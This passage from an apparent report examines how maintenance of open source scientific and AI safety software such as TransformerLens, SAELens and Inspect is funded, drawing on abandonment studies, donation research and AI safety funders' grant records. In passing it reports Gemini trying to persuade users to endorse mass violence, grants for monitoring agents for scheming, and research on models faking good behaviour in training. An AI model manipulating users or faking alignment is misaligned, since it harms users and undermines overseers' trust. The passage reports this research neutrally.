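Funders' own reviews seldom show what funding did for the software. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative reviewed 193 grants and found that a relatively high share of the projects followed good development practices, but such projects were more likely to win grants to begin with. A similar evaluation of Germany's Prototype Fund, which pays for early versions of new software, found that roughly 60 percent of its projects continued development after the money ended, according to *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024). It's hard to tell whether that is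 a good result without knowing how many would have continued anyway.

The fairest comparison would be with applicants who nearly won. In the second round of Britain's Research Software Maintenance Fund, up to 42 teams reached the full application stage but received no funding. If the fund asked all applicants for permission to follow their projects, it could learn more from these teams than from another set of final reports.

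### How long scientific software lasts

*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of abandonment, covering 18,247 scientific software projects. The researchers started with 131 million public repositories and kept those with more than 300 commits (saved sets of changes), at least three authors and more than six months of continuous activity. They then used language models to identify the scientific projects from their introductory README files.

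A project counted as abandoned if nobody had committed a change in the six months before the data ended, in spring 2023. By that rule, 64 percent were abandoned. Longer thresholds, up to two years, did not change the direction of the results.

Many projects were still active when the data ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, a method common in medicine, which treats an active project's age as its minimum lifespan. A simple average would have been too low. Over a 15-year window, the average project lasted 6.4 years. Shared scientific infrastructure lasted 7.4 years, software for one field 6.5, and code written for a single publication 3.9. Computer science had the shortest average of any field, 5.7 years, which is a bad sign for interpretability libraries.

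A Cox model then estimated how much each feature of a project raises or lowers its risk of abandonment at any given age, holding the other measured features constant. A hazard ratio of 0.90 means a 10 percent lower risk. The survival rates in the last column below are 0.5 raised to the power of each hazard ratio.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | Survival rate, if 50% of otherwise similar projects survive |
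|---|---|---|
| Scientific infrastructure, compared with single-publication code | 0.55 | 68% |
| Software for one field, compared with single-publication code | 0.66 | 63% |
| A core author with a US government email address | 0.86 | 55% |
| README mentions a paper or funding | 0.90 | 54% |
| A core author with a .edu email address | 1.08 | 47% |

The funding result is weak evidence for funders. Malviya Thakur and colleagues put papers and funding in one category, so a project that cites a paper but never had a grant counts the same as one with a million-dollar grant. The language model also labelled this feature poorly, correctly identifying only about half of the READMEs that mentioned neither. Even if the link is real, survival could be the cause, since a project that lasts ten years has more time to collect papers and grants.

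How long software lasts also varies with its institutional backing, which is measured separately. This makes sense because government laboratories can employ the same developer for decades, while students and postdocs leave. But these differences are small compared with the effect of the software's purpose. Projects that other software depends on also last longer, perhaps because their users press for repairs or help make them.

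The study found that scientific projects had an 8 percent lower risk of abandonment than 36,494 other projects of similar size and age. It probably overestimates how long projects last, because the researchers left out any project whose last commit came before November 2018. A project started in 2008 therefore had to survive for ten years to be included. This may also explain much of why newer projects were far more likely to be abandoned, a result that surprised the researchers.

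### What Germany's contracts changed

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) is the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of a public funding programme. Domenech Burin works for the Sovereign Tech Agency, which runs the fund she evaluated. The study covers 12 repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects: the Python package site PyPI, its Ruby counterpart RubyGems, the data transfer tool curl, and tools for the Fortran language.

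She first found 62 unfunded repositories that were about as important as the funded ones, judging by their popularity and how many other programs depended on them. She then used a statistical method called generalised synthetic control to estimate how activity in those 62 rose and fell over the years, and how closely each funded repository had followed the same ups and downs before its contract. She used these patterns to predict each funded repository's activity without the contract. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual activity and this prediction.

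| Measure | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | Yes |
| Changes merged | +175% | Yes |
| Commits | +144% | Yes |
| Changes proposed | +138% | Yes |
| Issues closed | +127% | No |
| Contributors | +3% | No |
| Releases | −48% | No |

The direction of the first four results is believable, but 12 repositories from four projects are too small a sample to trust the exact sizes. A rise in commits is also to be expected, since the agency pays developers when they deliver agreed work. Still, the results show that the money paid for work the developers would not have done otherwise.

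Domenech Burin correctly concludes that there is no evidence that funding speeds up work on old problems, but there is little evidence against it either. The estimated increase in closed issues is large but too uncertain to settle the question, and curl's contract specifically paid for dealing with 122 known bugs. The fall in releases just missed statistical significance, and it may not reflect an effect of funding, because the model tracked releases badly even before the contracts began.

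The four projects are also a poor test of whether funding keeps software maintained, because PyPI and curl were never likely to be abandoned. A small research library with one tired maintainer might benefit far more from the same contract, or its development might stop as soon as the contract ended.

### What donations change

Donations through GitHub Sponsors come without milestones, so they show what developers do when funders let them choose their work. Conti and colleagues followed about 10,000 developers who had signed up to receive sponsorship, about a third of whom had received any by June 2022. They compared how sponsored developers' activity changed after their first payment with the change among developers who had signed up but never received one. This comparison controls for stable differences between the two groups, such as one having always been more active.

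After their first sponsorship, developers created 16 percent fewer new repositories and opened fewer issues, but the number of commits they made did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that payment weakens developers' inner motivation to start new things for the community. GitHub at first matched donations up to $5,000 in a developer's first year, which let the researchers test whether the amount mattered. Activity didn't change when the matching ended.

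A funder of maintenance might welcome this result, even though it looks bad for innovation, because a developer who starts fewer projects and writes as much code as before may be spending more time on the projects she already has. *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, by Medappa, Tunc and Li, provides some support for this reading. In a similar before-and-after comparison, they found that sponsored developers reviewed more of other people's proposed changes and proposed about as many of their own as before. Reviewing is maintenance work that few people do for fun. The same developers also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site, so some of the time for the extra reviewing may have come from time they used to spend helping users there.

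Most sponsorships are too small to change a maintainer's working life. In a survey reported in *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), half of maintainers said sponsorship motivated them fully or a great deal, while 22.5 percent said it didn't motivate them at all. The same paper found a slight short-term rise in development activity but no rise in discussion. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026) counted 7,343 recipients among 49,148 users of the service, and still lists the effect of sponsorship on project abandonment as an open question.

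### Which measures show maintenance

These studies mostly count commits and other activity because that data is easy to collect. A funder who wants to know whether software still works also needs other evidence.

| Measure | Link to maintenance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old examples and tests still pass on current systems | Strong | Covers only what the tests check |
| Time until a maintainer answers | Fairly strong | Automatic replies can make it look short |
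| Issues closed | Fairly strong | Some projects close old issues without fixing them |
| Releases | Moderate | Stable software needs few |
| Commits | Weak | New features and trivial edits count too |
| Downloads | Very weak | They measure use, and continue after maintainers leave |

Response time matters most for projects that rely on outside contributions, such as Inspect Evals. *Uncovering Scientific Software Sustainability through Community Engagement and Software Quality Metrics* (Ahmed, Malviya Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its measures because the speed of replies affects whether newcomers stay involved.

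The choice of measure can change which projects look healthy. In *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics*, Rahman, Watson and Eisty (2026) sorted projects once by long-term commit activity and once by whether their core developers had stayed. The two methods can lead to contradictory conclusions about test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run. A library might still receive many commits from short-term contributors after everyone who understood the whole of it has left.

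Payment makes these problems worse, because people adjust their behaviour to whatever number earns them money. Maintainers quoted in the Google Open Source Blog's *Community feedback* (2026) advise companies against paying by the number of proposed changes or reviews, which are easy to inflate. They suggest paying for a written report on what the maintainer did and plans to do next. Reports take more work to read, but they let maintainers explain why a month with few changes or reviews was still a good one.

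### Do AI coding agents make maintenance money less necessary?

If software agents can fix bugs and update dependencies, a maintainer might need much less paid time. The best long-term evidence comes from a company, not an open source project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told staff to use AI tools to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, and set no limit on the tools' use.

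In ten months, changes proposed per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. AI did not account for all of the increase, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

Much of the extra output was maintenance. In a less cautious version of the model, where all changes rose 1.8 times, bug fixes rose 2.6 times, while dependency updates, tests, documentation and clean-up rose about as much as changes overall. The data can't rule out that some of the fixes repaired faults AI had just introduced, but the share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise.

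Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The lower figure matters because maintainers often work on old code. In April 2026, the firm's spending on its main AI tool reached $856 a month per staff member. That is about $10,300 a year, slightly more than the largest small development grant from NumFOCUS. If a developer who costs $150,000 a year used AI that heavily, and the number of changes is a fair measure of work, then work that used to cost $150,000 would cost about $111,000 in newer code, including the AI spending, a saving of 26 percent. In older code it would cost about $143,000, a saving of 5 percent.

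These figures may be out of date, because the study ended in April 2026 and models have improved since. Better agents may do well on old code too. But the opposing problem grows as agents get better at writing.

Someone has to check what the agents write. At the firm, the number of proposed changes tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share of changes reviewed by humans fell from 89 to 68 percent, and human reviewers often approved changes without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. After the first human review, changes written by AI took about 20 percent longer to be approved than other changes of the same size.

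An open source maintainer is in a weaker position than that firm. The firm paid its reviewers, and the changes they reviewed came from colleagues who would still be there next month. Anyone can use an AI agent to change a public library's code and submit the result, and the maintainer can't tell at a glance whether the sender understood it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that the extra output from AI concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Domenech Burin notes that AI-generated noise in issue trackers has made the number of new issues harder to interpret.

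Security reports add to the same queue. AI has made it easier to search for flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview credits were meant to encourage such searches. The searches help users, but someone still has to reproduce each reported fault, decide whether an attacker could exploit it, and release a fix. If a library goes from five reports a month to 20, and each takes two hours, the work rises from 10 hours to 40. Even if AI halves the time per report, the maintainer still spends 20 hours a month on them, twice as much as before.

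A maintainer could hand the reviewing to AI as well, as the firm largely did. That may be fine for a web application, where a bad change often shows up as a crash or a complaint, but a fault in research software can produce a plausible wrong number that nobody notices for a year. He and colleagues warn that their quality measures would miss such slow damage. Automated review is safest where tests can compare new results with trusted old ones, but Rahman, Watson and Eisty found that test coverage in scientific software is generally low.

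The tasks that now take less time are those where a computer can check the result, such as updating a dependency when good tests exist, fixing a bug that someone can reproduce, writing more tests, and correcting the manual after a command changes. The maintainers of an interpretability library can probably get old models to load again after an update much faster than they could two years ago.

Deciding whether to accept a change, or whether a security report is real, still takes nearly as much time as it used to, and popular projects probably spend more time on this work in total. Someone must also judge whether a method still measures what researchers think it measures, and take responsibility for a release. These jobs need a person who knows the software and has time for it. A small grant can now pay for more repairs than it used to, but a library's maintainers may struggle to accept them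 if none of their reviewing time is paid.

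## What AI safety funders ask for and what they fund

General research funders are unlikely to pay for an interpretability library's upkeep, so its maintainers mostly have to turn to funders that specialise in AI safety. These funders have grown quickly, and whether they pay for upkeep depends mainly on what kinds of work they choose to look for.

### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives more to AI safety than all the other funders in the table below combined. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

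| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Staff look for projects and run some open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Staff advise large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Evaluators rank applications for donors |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | No open applications in mid-2026 |
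| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Open calls, mainly for academics |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Regrantors and other donors pick projects |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No open applications in mid-2026 |

Many of these figures are estimates. The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving includes only its 226 published grants, and the Longview forecast assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. The figures also count some money twice, because funders give through one another. But the order of magnitude is clear enough. 0.25% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 would have paid six or seven developers $150,000 each for a year.

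### How they choose

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement with the funder that includes writing up neglected projects, pitching them to people who might carry them out, and processing unsolicited proposals. To get a grant, a maintainer who is busy fixing bugs may need someone on the staff to notice her library.

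The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, uses a procedure called the S-process. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains how it works. Each evaluator ranks the projects by priority. Each donor then decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving away $9 million and another $3 million, and both want to support a library that needs $200,000, they pay $150,000 and $50,000.

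The S-process should suit specialised tools fairly well, because one enthusiastic evaluator may be enough to get a tool funded if a donor trusts her. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that also uses the S-process, expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to run a round about every three months after that. It accepts individuals and companies as well as charities, so a maintainer could apply without a fiscal sponsor.

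Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, people who award the money at their own discretion, often within days. According to Manifund, 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million in 2025. Many of them do safety research or run organisations, and choose grants in their spare time.

### Calls for research and new benchmarks

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, none of which is maintaining tools. The areas include models that fake good behaviour during training and interpretability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a good interpretability method should be able to solve.

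Applicants could propose work outside the list, although the listed areas had priority. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for:

- research expenses, such as computing power and access to commercial models;
- a single project, including salaries, usually for six months to two years;
- the start-up costs of a new academic laboratory;
- general support for an existing nonprofit research organisation;
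- a new research organisation, or a new team at an existing one.

These rules did not exclude maintenance. A nonprofit could have used general support to maintain its library, and an independent maintainer could have applied for project funding to cover her salary. But she would have had to present two years of bug fixes and releases as research, and compete with people proposing experiments on the funder's preferred topics.

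The funder's limit on indirect costs was another obstacle, because it was 10 percent of direct costs and NumFOCUS charges its sponsored projects 15 percent. A NumFOCUS project with $100,000 of direct costs would have been $5,000 short unless the funder or NumFOCUS made an exception.

The call also created more work for existing tools. In its guide to the research areas, Coefficient Giving tells people with new methods for finding features, the concepts a model represents internally, to compare those methods with existing techniques on SAEBench where appropriate. SAEBench tests sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. Applicants who wanted to steer or monitor models by looking inside them had to compare their methods with strong alternatives. These comparisons are good science, but researchers can only make them if the old methods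 and tests still run.

Another call that closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, came closer to paying for software. Open Philanthropy invited proposals to build on Inspect. Applicants could create realistic sandboxes (closed-off environments where an AI agent can act without doing harm), create tools for designing AI graders, or move existing evaluations to Inspect. The sandboxes and grading tools are new development under the strict rule. Moving an evaluation would be maintenance if the original no longer ran. Otherwise it would be new development, because it gives Inspect's users something they didn't have before. Open Philanthropy also encouraged applicants with new benchmarks to use Inspect, which would give its maintainers more users to support.

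In an earlier call, in November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. The call did not cover existing software, because every project had to create a benchmark and report how at least one agent performed on it. Open Philanthropy offered $300,000 to $3 million for six months to two years, and closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million.

The Center for Open Science received $1.7 million over two years for a benchmark of how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research (Good Ventures, *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*, 2024). The Algorithmic Research Group received $1,052,500 for tests of whether models can speed up AI research (Good Ventures, *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*, 2024). Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based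 office and programming tasks (Open Philanthropy, *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web based tasks*). A benchmark of web-based tasks can break whenever the software behind them changes, so it will probably need repairs long before researchers lose interest in it.

### Other funders' calls

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, closed its latest call in May 2026. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, the call's listing, gives two grant sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to over $5 million, for one to three years. Grantees could also get computing power, credits for commercial models and help from software engineers, who might do some of a research team's maintenance. But the call's aims were to understand, measure and correct misalignment and to oversee very capable systems, so a proposal only to maintain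 a library would not have fit well.

The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund also ties its grants to the institute's research agenda, but its payment terms suit maintainers. UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* explains that the institute first planned to pay grantees when they finished, then switched to monthly payments in arrears after applicants complained. A maintainer on those terms has to cover about a month of wages, compared with three months or more under a German contract with quarterly milestones.

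The Cooperative AI Foundation's newer call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is for foundational research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The foundation expects market forces to deal with some of these problems and wants to fund work on the ones they miss. Free software for studying those problems is also something market forces miss.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which opened in August 2026, offers money for "infrastructure", but mainly in a sense other than software. Its example is field-building, which usually means recruiting and training people. MATS also uses the word to mean support for the field and for new organisations. A search of funding calls for "infrastructure" would therefore overstate the money available for software.

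The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, about the right amount for a library with one maintainer. But it supports existing organisations only when they start something new, so maintainers who need funding for another year of upkeep would have to come up with a new project.

### What the awards paid for

Funders can pay for upkeep without advertising it, so their calls could be misleading. The best public record is Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists all 146 grants that regrantors made from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2 million. The table classifies these grants by title under the strict rule.

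| Type of grant | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, possibly with new functions (Inspect Evals, TransformerLens, SAELens) | 7 | $75,000 |
| Probably new functions for an existing tool (Inspect) | 2 | $20,000 |
| New benchmarks and test environments | 5 | $11,000 |
| Everything else | 132 | $1.9 million |

At most 4 percent of the money went to maintenance. Even counting the Inspect grants, four projects shared $95,000, which would pay one developer for about seven and a half months. A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI received $100,000.

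The regrantors, however, gave existing tools about nine times as much as projects whose titles name a benchmark or a new test environment. Titles are an imperfect guide, and another $41,000 went to research on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which may have produced new tests. Most of the money had little to do with software. The largest recipient, at $365,000, was Forethought, which does strategic research on the arrival of very capable AI.

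All nine tool grants, totalling $95,000, came from four regrantors. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave $40,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave $30,000. People who work with these tools probably notice sooner than others when the maintainers run short of money, but they may also favour the tools their own teams use.

AI companies and philanthropists jointly finance the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, all of them are new research, tests or tools. For example, FutureHouse received money for benchmarks of AI-designed experiments, and Apollo Research for programs that monitor AI agents for signs of scheming. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on "narrowly-scoped research projects".

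Coefficient Giving's record matters far more than either of these, but it's much harder to classify. A published grant typically comes with a sentence or two on its purpose. This is enough to show that the Center for Open Science was paid for a new benchmark, but a grant for general support can cover anything an organisation does. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to publish a breakdown, so the share of its $400 million that went to maintenance in 2025 is unknown. It could be the largest funder of maintenance in AI safety, since even 0.1 percent would be $400,000, more than four times what Manifund's regrantors gave to existing tools.

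The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants for nine years, some of them to independent developers. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that it paid out $5.4 million in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024, after accepting 19 percent of applications. Twenty-five grantees, who received about 15 percent of the money, asked to be anonymous in public entries. The fund does not seem to have published a later report before it closed in August 2026. Its database of public grants leaves out confidential ones, so it's unclear how much software upkeep the fund paid for in 2025 and 2026.

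### Founders Pledge and the EvalEval Coalition

Founders Pledge, a smaller funder, is a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It gives the amount of each grant and its reasons for making it. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million. Two of them, worth $401,600, support policy work and coordination between organisations. The other three are for evaluating AI models.

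| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Develop tests of whether models manipulate people | New evaluation work |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Run a six-month task force on the same subject | New evaluation work |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Build a public dashboard of evaluation results | New development |

The EvalEval Coalition is a group of about 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, and often nobody has recorded the test conditions that would explain why. To address this, the coalition has built a standard format for results, which the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has adopted. The grant pays for Eval Cards, a dashboard where people can read and compare results in that format.

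The dashboard makes existing work more useful, but it is still a new function. Maintaining the standard would mean fixing ambiguities, adapting it as tests change, and helping testers who have trouble with it. Founders Pledge mentions no money for this work, and the dashboard will need maintenance too. New evaluation work received 11 times as much as the coalition.

Founders Pledge had good reasons for its choices. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Few maintenance grants could show an effect like that. The EU's AI Office was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and needed ways to measure manipulation before then.

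Founders Pledge wants regulators to learn from earlier rounds of testing instead of starting from scratch each time. To make that possible, the manipulation tests have to keep working on next year's models. Apart's task force lasts only six months, and someone will have to maintain whatever it produces after that.

### The case for risky bets

Many safety funders expect most of their grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. EA Funds gives this reasoning for the Transformative AI Fund, and ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund's approach to that of a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. On this view, paying for maintenance of a known tool wastes a funder's willingness to take risks.

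Manifund's favourite example is a $143,000 grant to the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund values its early stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. Because that calculation counts later funding as a result, it shows that the regrantors spotted a group other funders would want to support, but not that the group has made AI safer.

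Some of the bets Manifund is proudest of were on software, including early grants to Neuronpedia and to the developer of SAELens. A tool that succeeds needs upkeep, so funders who make risky bets on new tools also have reason to pay for maintenance. Suppose a funder gives $25,000 each to 20 new tools, and only one catches on. It saves researchers $400,000 worth of work a year, but without upkeep it stops running after 18 months. The funder has then spent $500,000 to save $600,000 worth of work, or $1.20 for every dollar. If it also pays $40,000 a year to keep the tool running for five years, it spends another $200,000 and saves another $1.4 million worth of work, or $7 for every dollar of upkeep.

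The numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend much on them. A funder can see which existing tools people use, but has to guess which new ones will succeed.

The calculation fails if an AI lab or a larger foundation would have maintained the tool anyway, because the extra $200,000 would then achieve nothing. EA Funds relies on other funders stepping in, since it plans to leave established organisations to the institutional funders that it thinks already serve them well. That is plausible for a research group like Timaeus, which can hire staff and apply for a large grant, but less so for a library with one part-time maintainer, because the largest institutional funder hasn't asked for upkeep in its funding calls.

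### Do methods change too fast to maintain?

A funder may also reasonably doubt that today's tools will matter in two years, because benchmarks can become outdated quickly. Open Philanthropy pointed out in 2025 that models scored below 2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at its release, and that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 25 percent. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score at 94 percent by September 2026. A benchmark that nearly every new model passes no longer does much to show which is more capable, so it makes sense to pay for a harder one instead of refining the old one.

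Interpretability methods also fall out of use. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied way of finding features. If that search succeeds, a library devoted to sparse autoencoders will lose many of its users, and a five-year contract to maintain it would look unwise.

The argument is much weaker for software that serves many methods. Researchers would still need Inspect if they replaced every benchmark they run on it. A library that records what happens inside a model is useful for sparse autoencoders, simpler probes, and probably later methods too. Fast change makes maintaining this shared software more urgent, because each new model can break it.

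Open Philanthropy's requirements show that even an outdated method can be worth keeping for comparison. If its code no longer runs, each team that wants to compare a new method with it has to repair the code first. A sensible funder could therefore pay for shared frameworks over several years and particular methods one year at a time, and stop funding most benchmarks once models have mastered them.

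### Can general support cover upkeep?

Funders could reply that their general support already pays for maintenance. An organisation with $3 million in general support could have an engineer who earns $150,000 a year spend one day a week on a shared tool. That time would cost $30,000 a year, about as much as several of Manifund's tool grants combined, and no public record would show it. General support also suits work that nobody can plan in advance.

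However, it reaches only tools that belong to an organisation with that kind of money. TransformerLens needed bridge funding in the summer of 2025, while Open Philanthropy was still considering proposals for its $40 million call. Inside an organisation, maintenance also competes with research that staff can publish. A director can move a tool's engineer to a new paper without telling its users, who may find out only when their questions go unanswered.

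Funders could find out how much upkeep they support by asking grantees roughly how many hours their staff spend on software that outsiders use. Answering would take a grantee a few minutes a year, and funders would also learn which tools depend on unwritten arrangements.

### The shortage of grantmakers

The most practical reason for neglecting maintenance may be that the grants it needs are small. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, argues that most of the money donors hope to give is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. Coefficient Giving's average published grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. To give away $1 million in grants of $40,000, its staff would have to investigate 25 projects instead of one.

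New money could make this worse. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, and argues for backing founders now because the field will run short of organisations to spend it. Maintenance could absorb only a small part of that money, perhaps a few million dollars a year, but it doesn't need a founder because the software and its users already exist.

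Renewing a maintenance grant should also take less time than judging a new project, because the funder knows the people and can check whether they published releases, answered users and kept old examples running. But when a funder closes, the maintainer has to start again with people who don't know her work. The Long-Term Future Fund closed after nine years because its managers wanted to do other work, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too.

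A large funder could avoid most of the vetting by giving $1 million to an intermediary that spends it only on upkeep. The intermediary could hire users of the tools to decide which ones to fund, as Manifund in effect does, and could promise support for several years instead of a few months. Coefficient Giving already funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making small grants of its own in 2026.

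## Paying for interpretability libraries: TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia

Three shared interpretability tools have depended on small AI safety grants, often with gaps in funding. TransformerLens gives researchers access to the numbers inside a language model. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, which turn those numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. One feature might respond to text about dogs and another to errors in computer code. Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each feature, showing which texts activate it and an explanation written by an AI model. Visitors can also strengthen a feature and see how the model's answers change.

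Every new language model creates work for all three projects. TransformerLens needs code that fits the model's design. Researchers who use SAELens have to train new autoencoders, because the numbers inside two models mean different things and an autoencoder for one is no use on the other. Neuronpedia then needs new pages, sometimes millions. Decode Research, the group behind SAELens and Neuronpedia, uses TransformerLens in its code, so a delay in updating TransformerLens can delay the other two.

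### Who has paid for TransformerLens

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens and later left it to others. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, became its main maintainer in April 2024, working part-time. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reports that he and about 20 contributors cleared the queue of proposed changes in his first month, merging around 30, many of which had waited a long time for an answer. Many reported issues were still open, and he expected requests for new models to become a much bigger problem.

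| When | Amount | Payer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $50,000 | Long-Term Future Fund | Meyer's work on open source interpretability tools |
| 2024 | $90,000 (reported) | Long-Term Future Fund | A primary maintainer |
| Summer 2025 | $13,000 | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | Two months' work on version 3 |
| Probably late 2025 | Not public | Not public | Full-time development until the end of the year |
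| Since February 2026 | Not public | Not public | A new primary maintainer, who may be unpaid |

The first two rows are somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list the $50,000 grant in the fund's report, but their description of it doesn't mention TransformerLens. Meyer received the money eight months before he took over the library, so he may have spent some of it on other tools. The $90,000 grant is not in that report, which covers grants only up to early 2024.

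If both grants went entirely to TransformerLens, the known payments between August 2023 and the summer of 2025 come to $153,000, enough to employ one developer at $150,000 a year for about a year. Without the $90,000, the remaining $63,000 would cover about five months.

In his 2025 request on Manifund, TransformerLens maintainer Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. If donors gave the full $30,000, he would manage the library for the rest of 2025. At $10,000 for two months, a full-time maintainer would earn $60,000 a year, well below what an engineer with his experience could expect from a US software company. Meyer therefore probably bore some of the cost of maintaining the library himself.

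Nanda suggested that Meyer apply, then paid the first $13,000. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he had no financial interest in it. By then more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from the AI testing organisations METR and Apollo Research.

Meyer later told donors that someone had funded full-time development "through the end of the year", but didn't say who. By February 2026 he needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, an engineer who had worked with him before, became the primary maintainer. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), Larson thanks Meyer and the contributors but doesn't mention a funder or say whether anyone pays him.

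The handover went well partly by luck. Larson had followed the new version since summer 2025 and contributed code since the autumn, so he already knew the software when Meyer stepped back. Meyer stayed available while Larson finished the release. No funder appears to have arranged this overlap. Without it, a new maintainer could have needed months to learn a half-finished design.

The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, so it can't help with the next funding gap. Its manager explains in *Closing the LTFF* that grants to individuals were among those that could be legally complex and take a disproportionate amount of time. An independent maintainer like Meyer needs this kind of grant. The fund planned to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons is probably a better place for Larson to apply than the fund's successor, which wants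 new projects.

### What the bridge grant bought

Before version 3, TransformerLens contained its own general implementation of the transformer, the design behind most language models. To add a model, a developer had to reproduce its calculations inside TransformerLens and check that the results matched the original. The original usually came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and publishes code for running them. Any difference between the two could lead researchers to study behaviour that the real model didn't have.

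The new system, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face code directly, so nobody has to rewrite the model for TransformerLens. For each model architecture, a developer writes an adapter that identifies the main parts, such as the layers and the attention mechanism. TransformerLens can then attach its measuring points to those parts under the same names in every model, so researchers can work with different models in the same way.

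Meyer reported that the test version could in theory load almost 5,000 models, compared with about 200 before. When Larson released the finished version in April 2026, he put the figure at 9,000. These totals exaggerate the change, because thousands of models can share one architecture. The number of supported architectures roughly doubled, from about two dozen in version 2.0 to 48. TransformerLens also publishes a list of the models its developers have tested from end to end, which is a safer guide than the total.

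Under the strict rule, this work is mixed, because it keeps old models usable and adds thousands of others. It should also make later maintenance cheaper. If 12 important architectures appear in a year, and each takes ten working days to support with the old method and two with the new, the work falls from 120 days to 24. At $150,000 for a year of 240 working days, that saves $60,000 a year.

Those numbers are invented, and the saving would be financial only if someone had been paying for all 120 days. TransformerLens never had that much paid time, so requests for models piled up. The main benefit will probably be that its users can study models sooner.

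The rewrite also cost far more than the bridge grant. The plan was to reach a test version in two months, but Larson describes more than a year of design and development before the release. And it left new upkeep:

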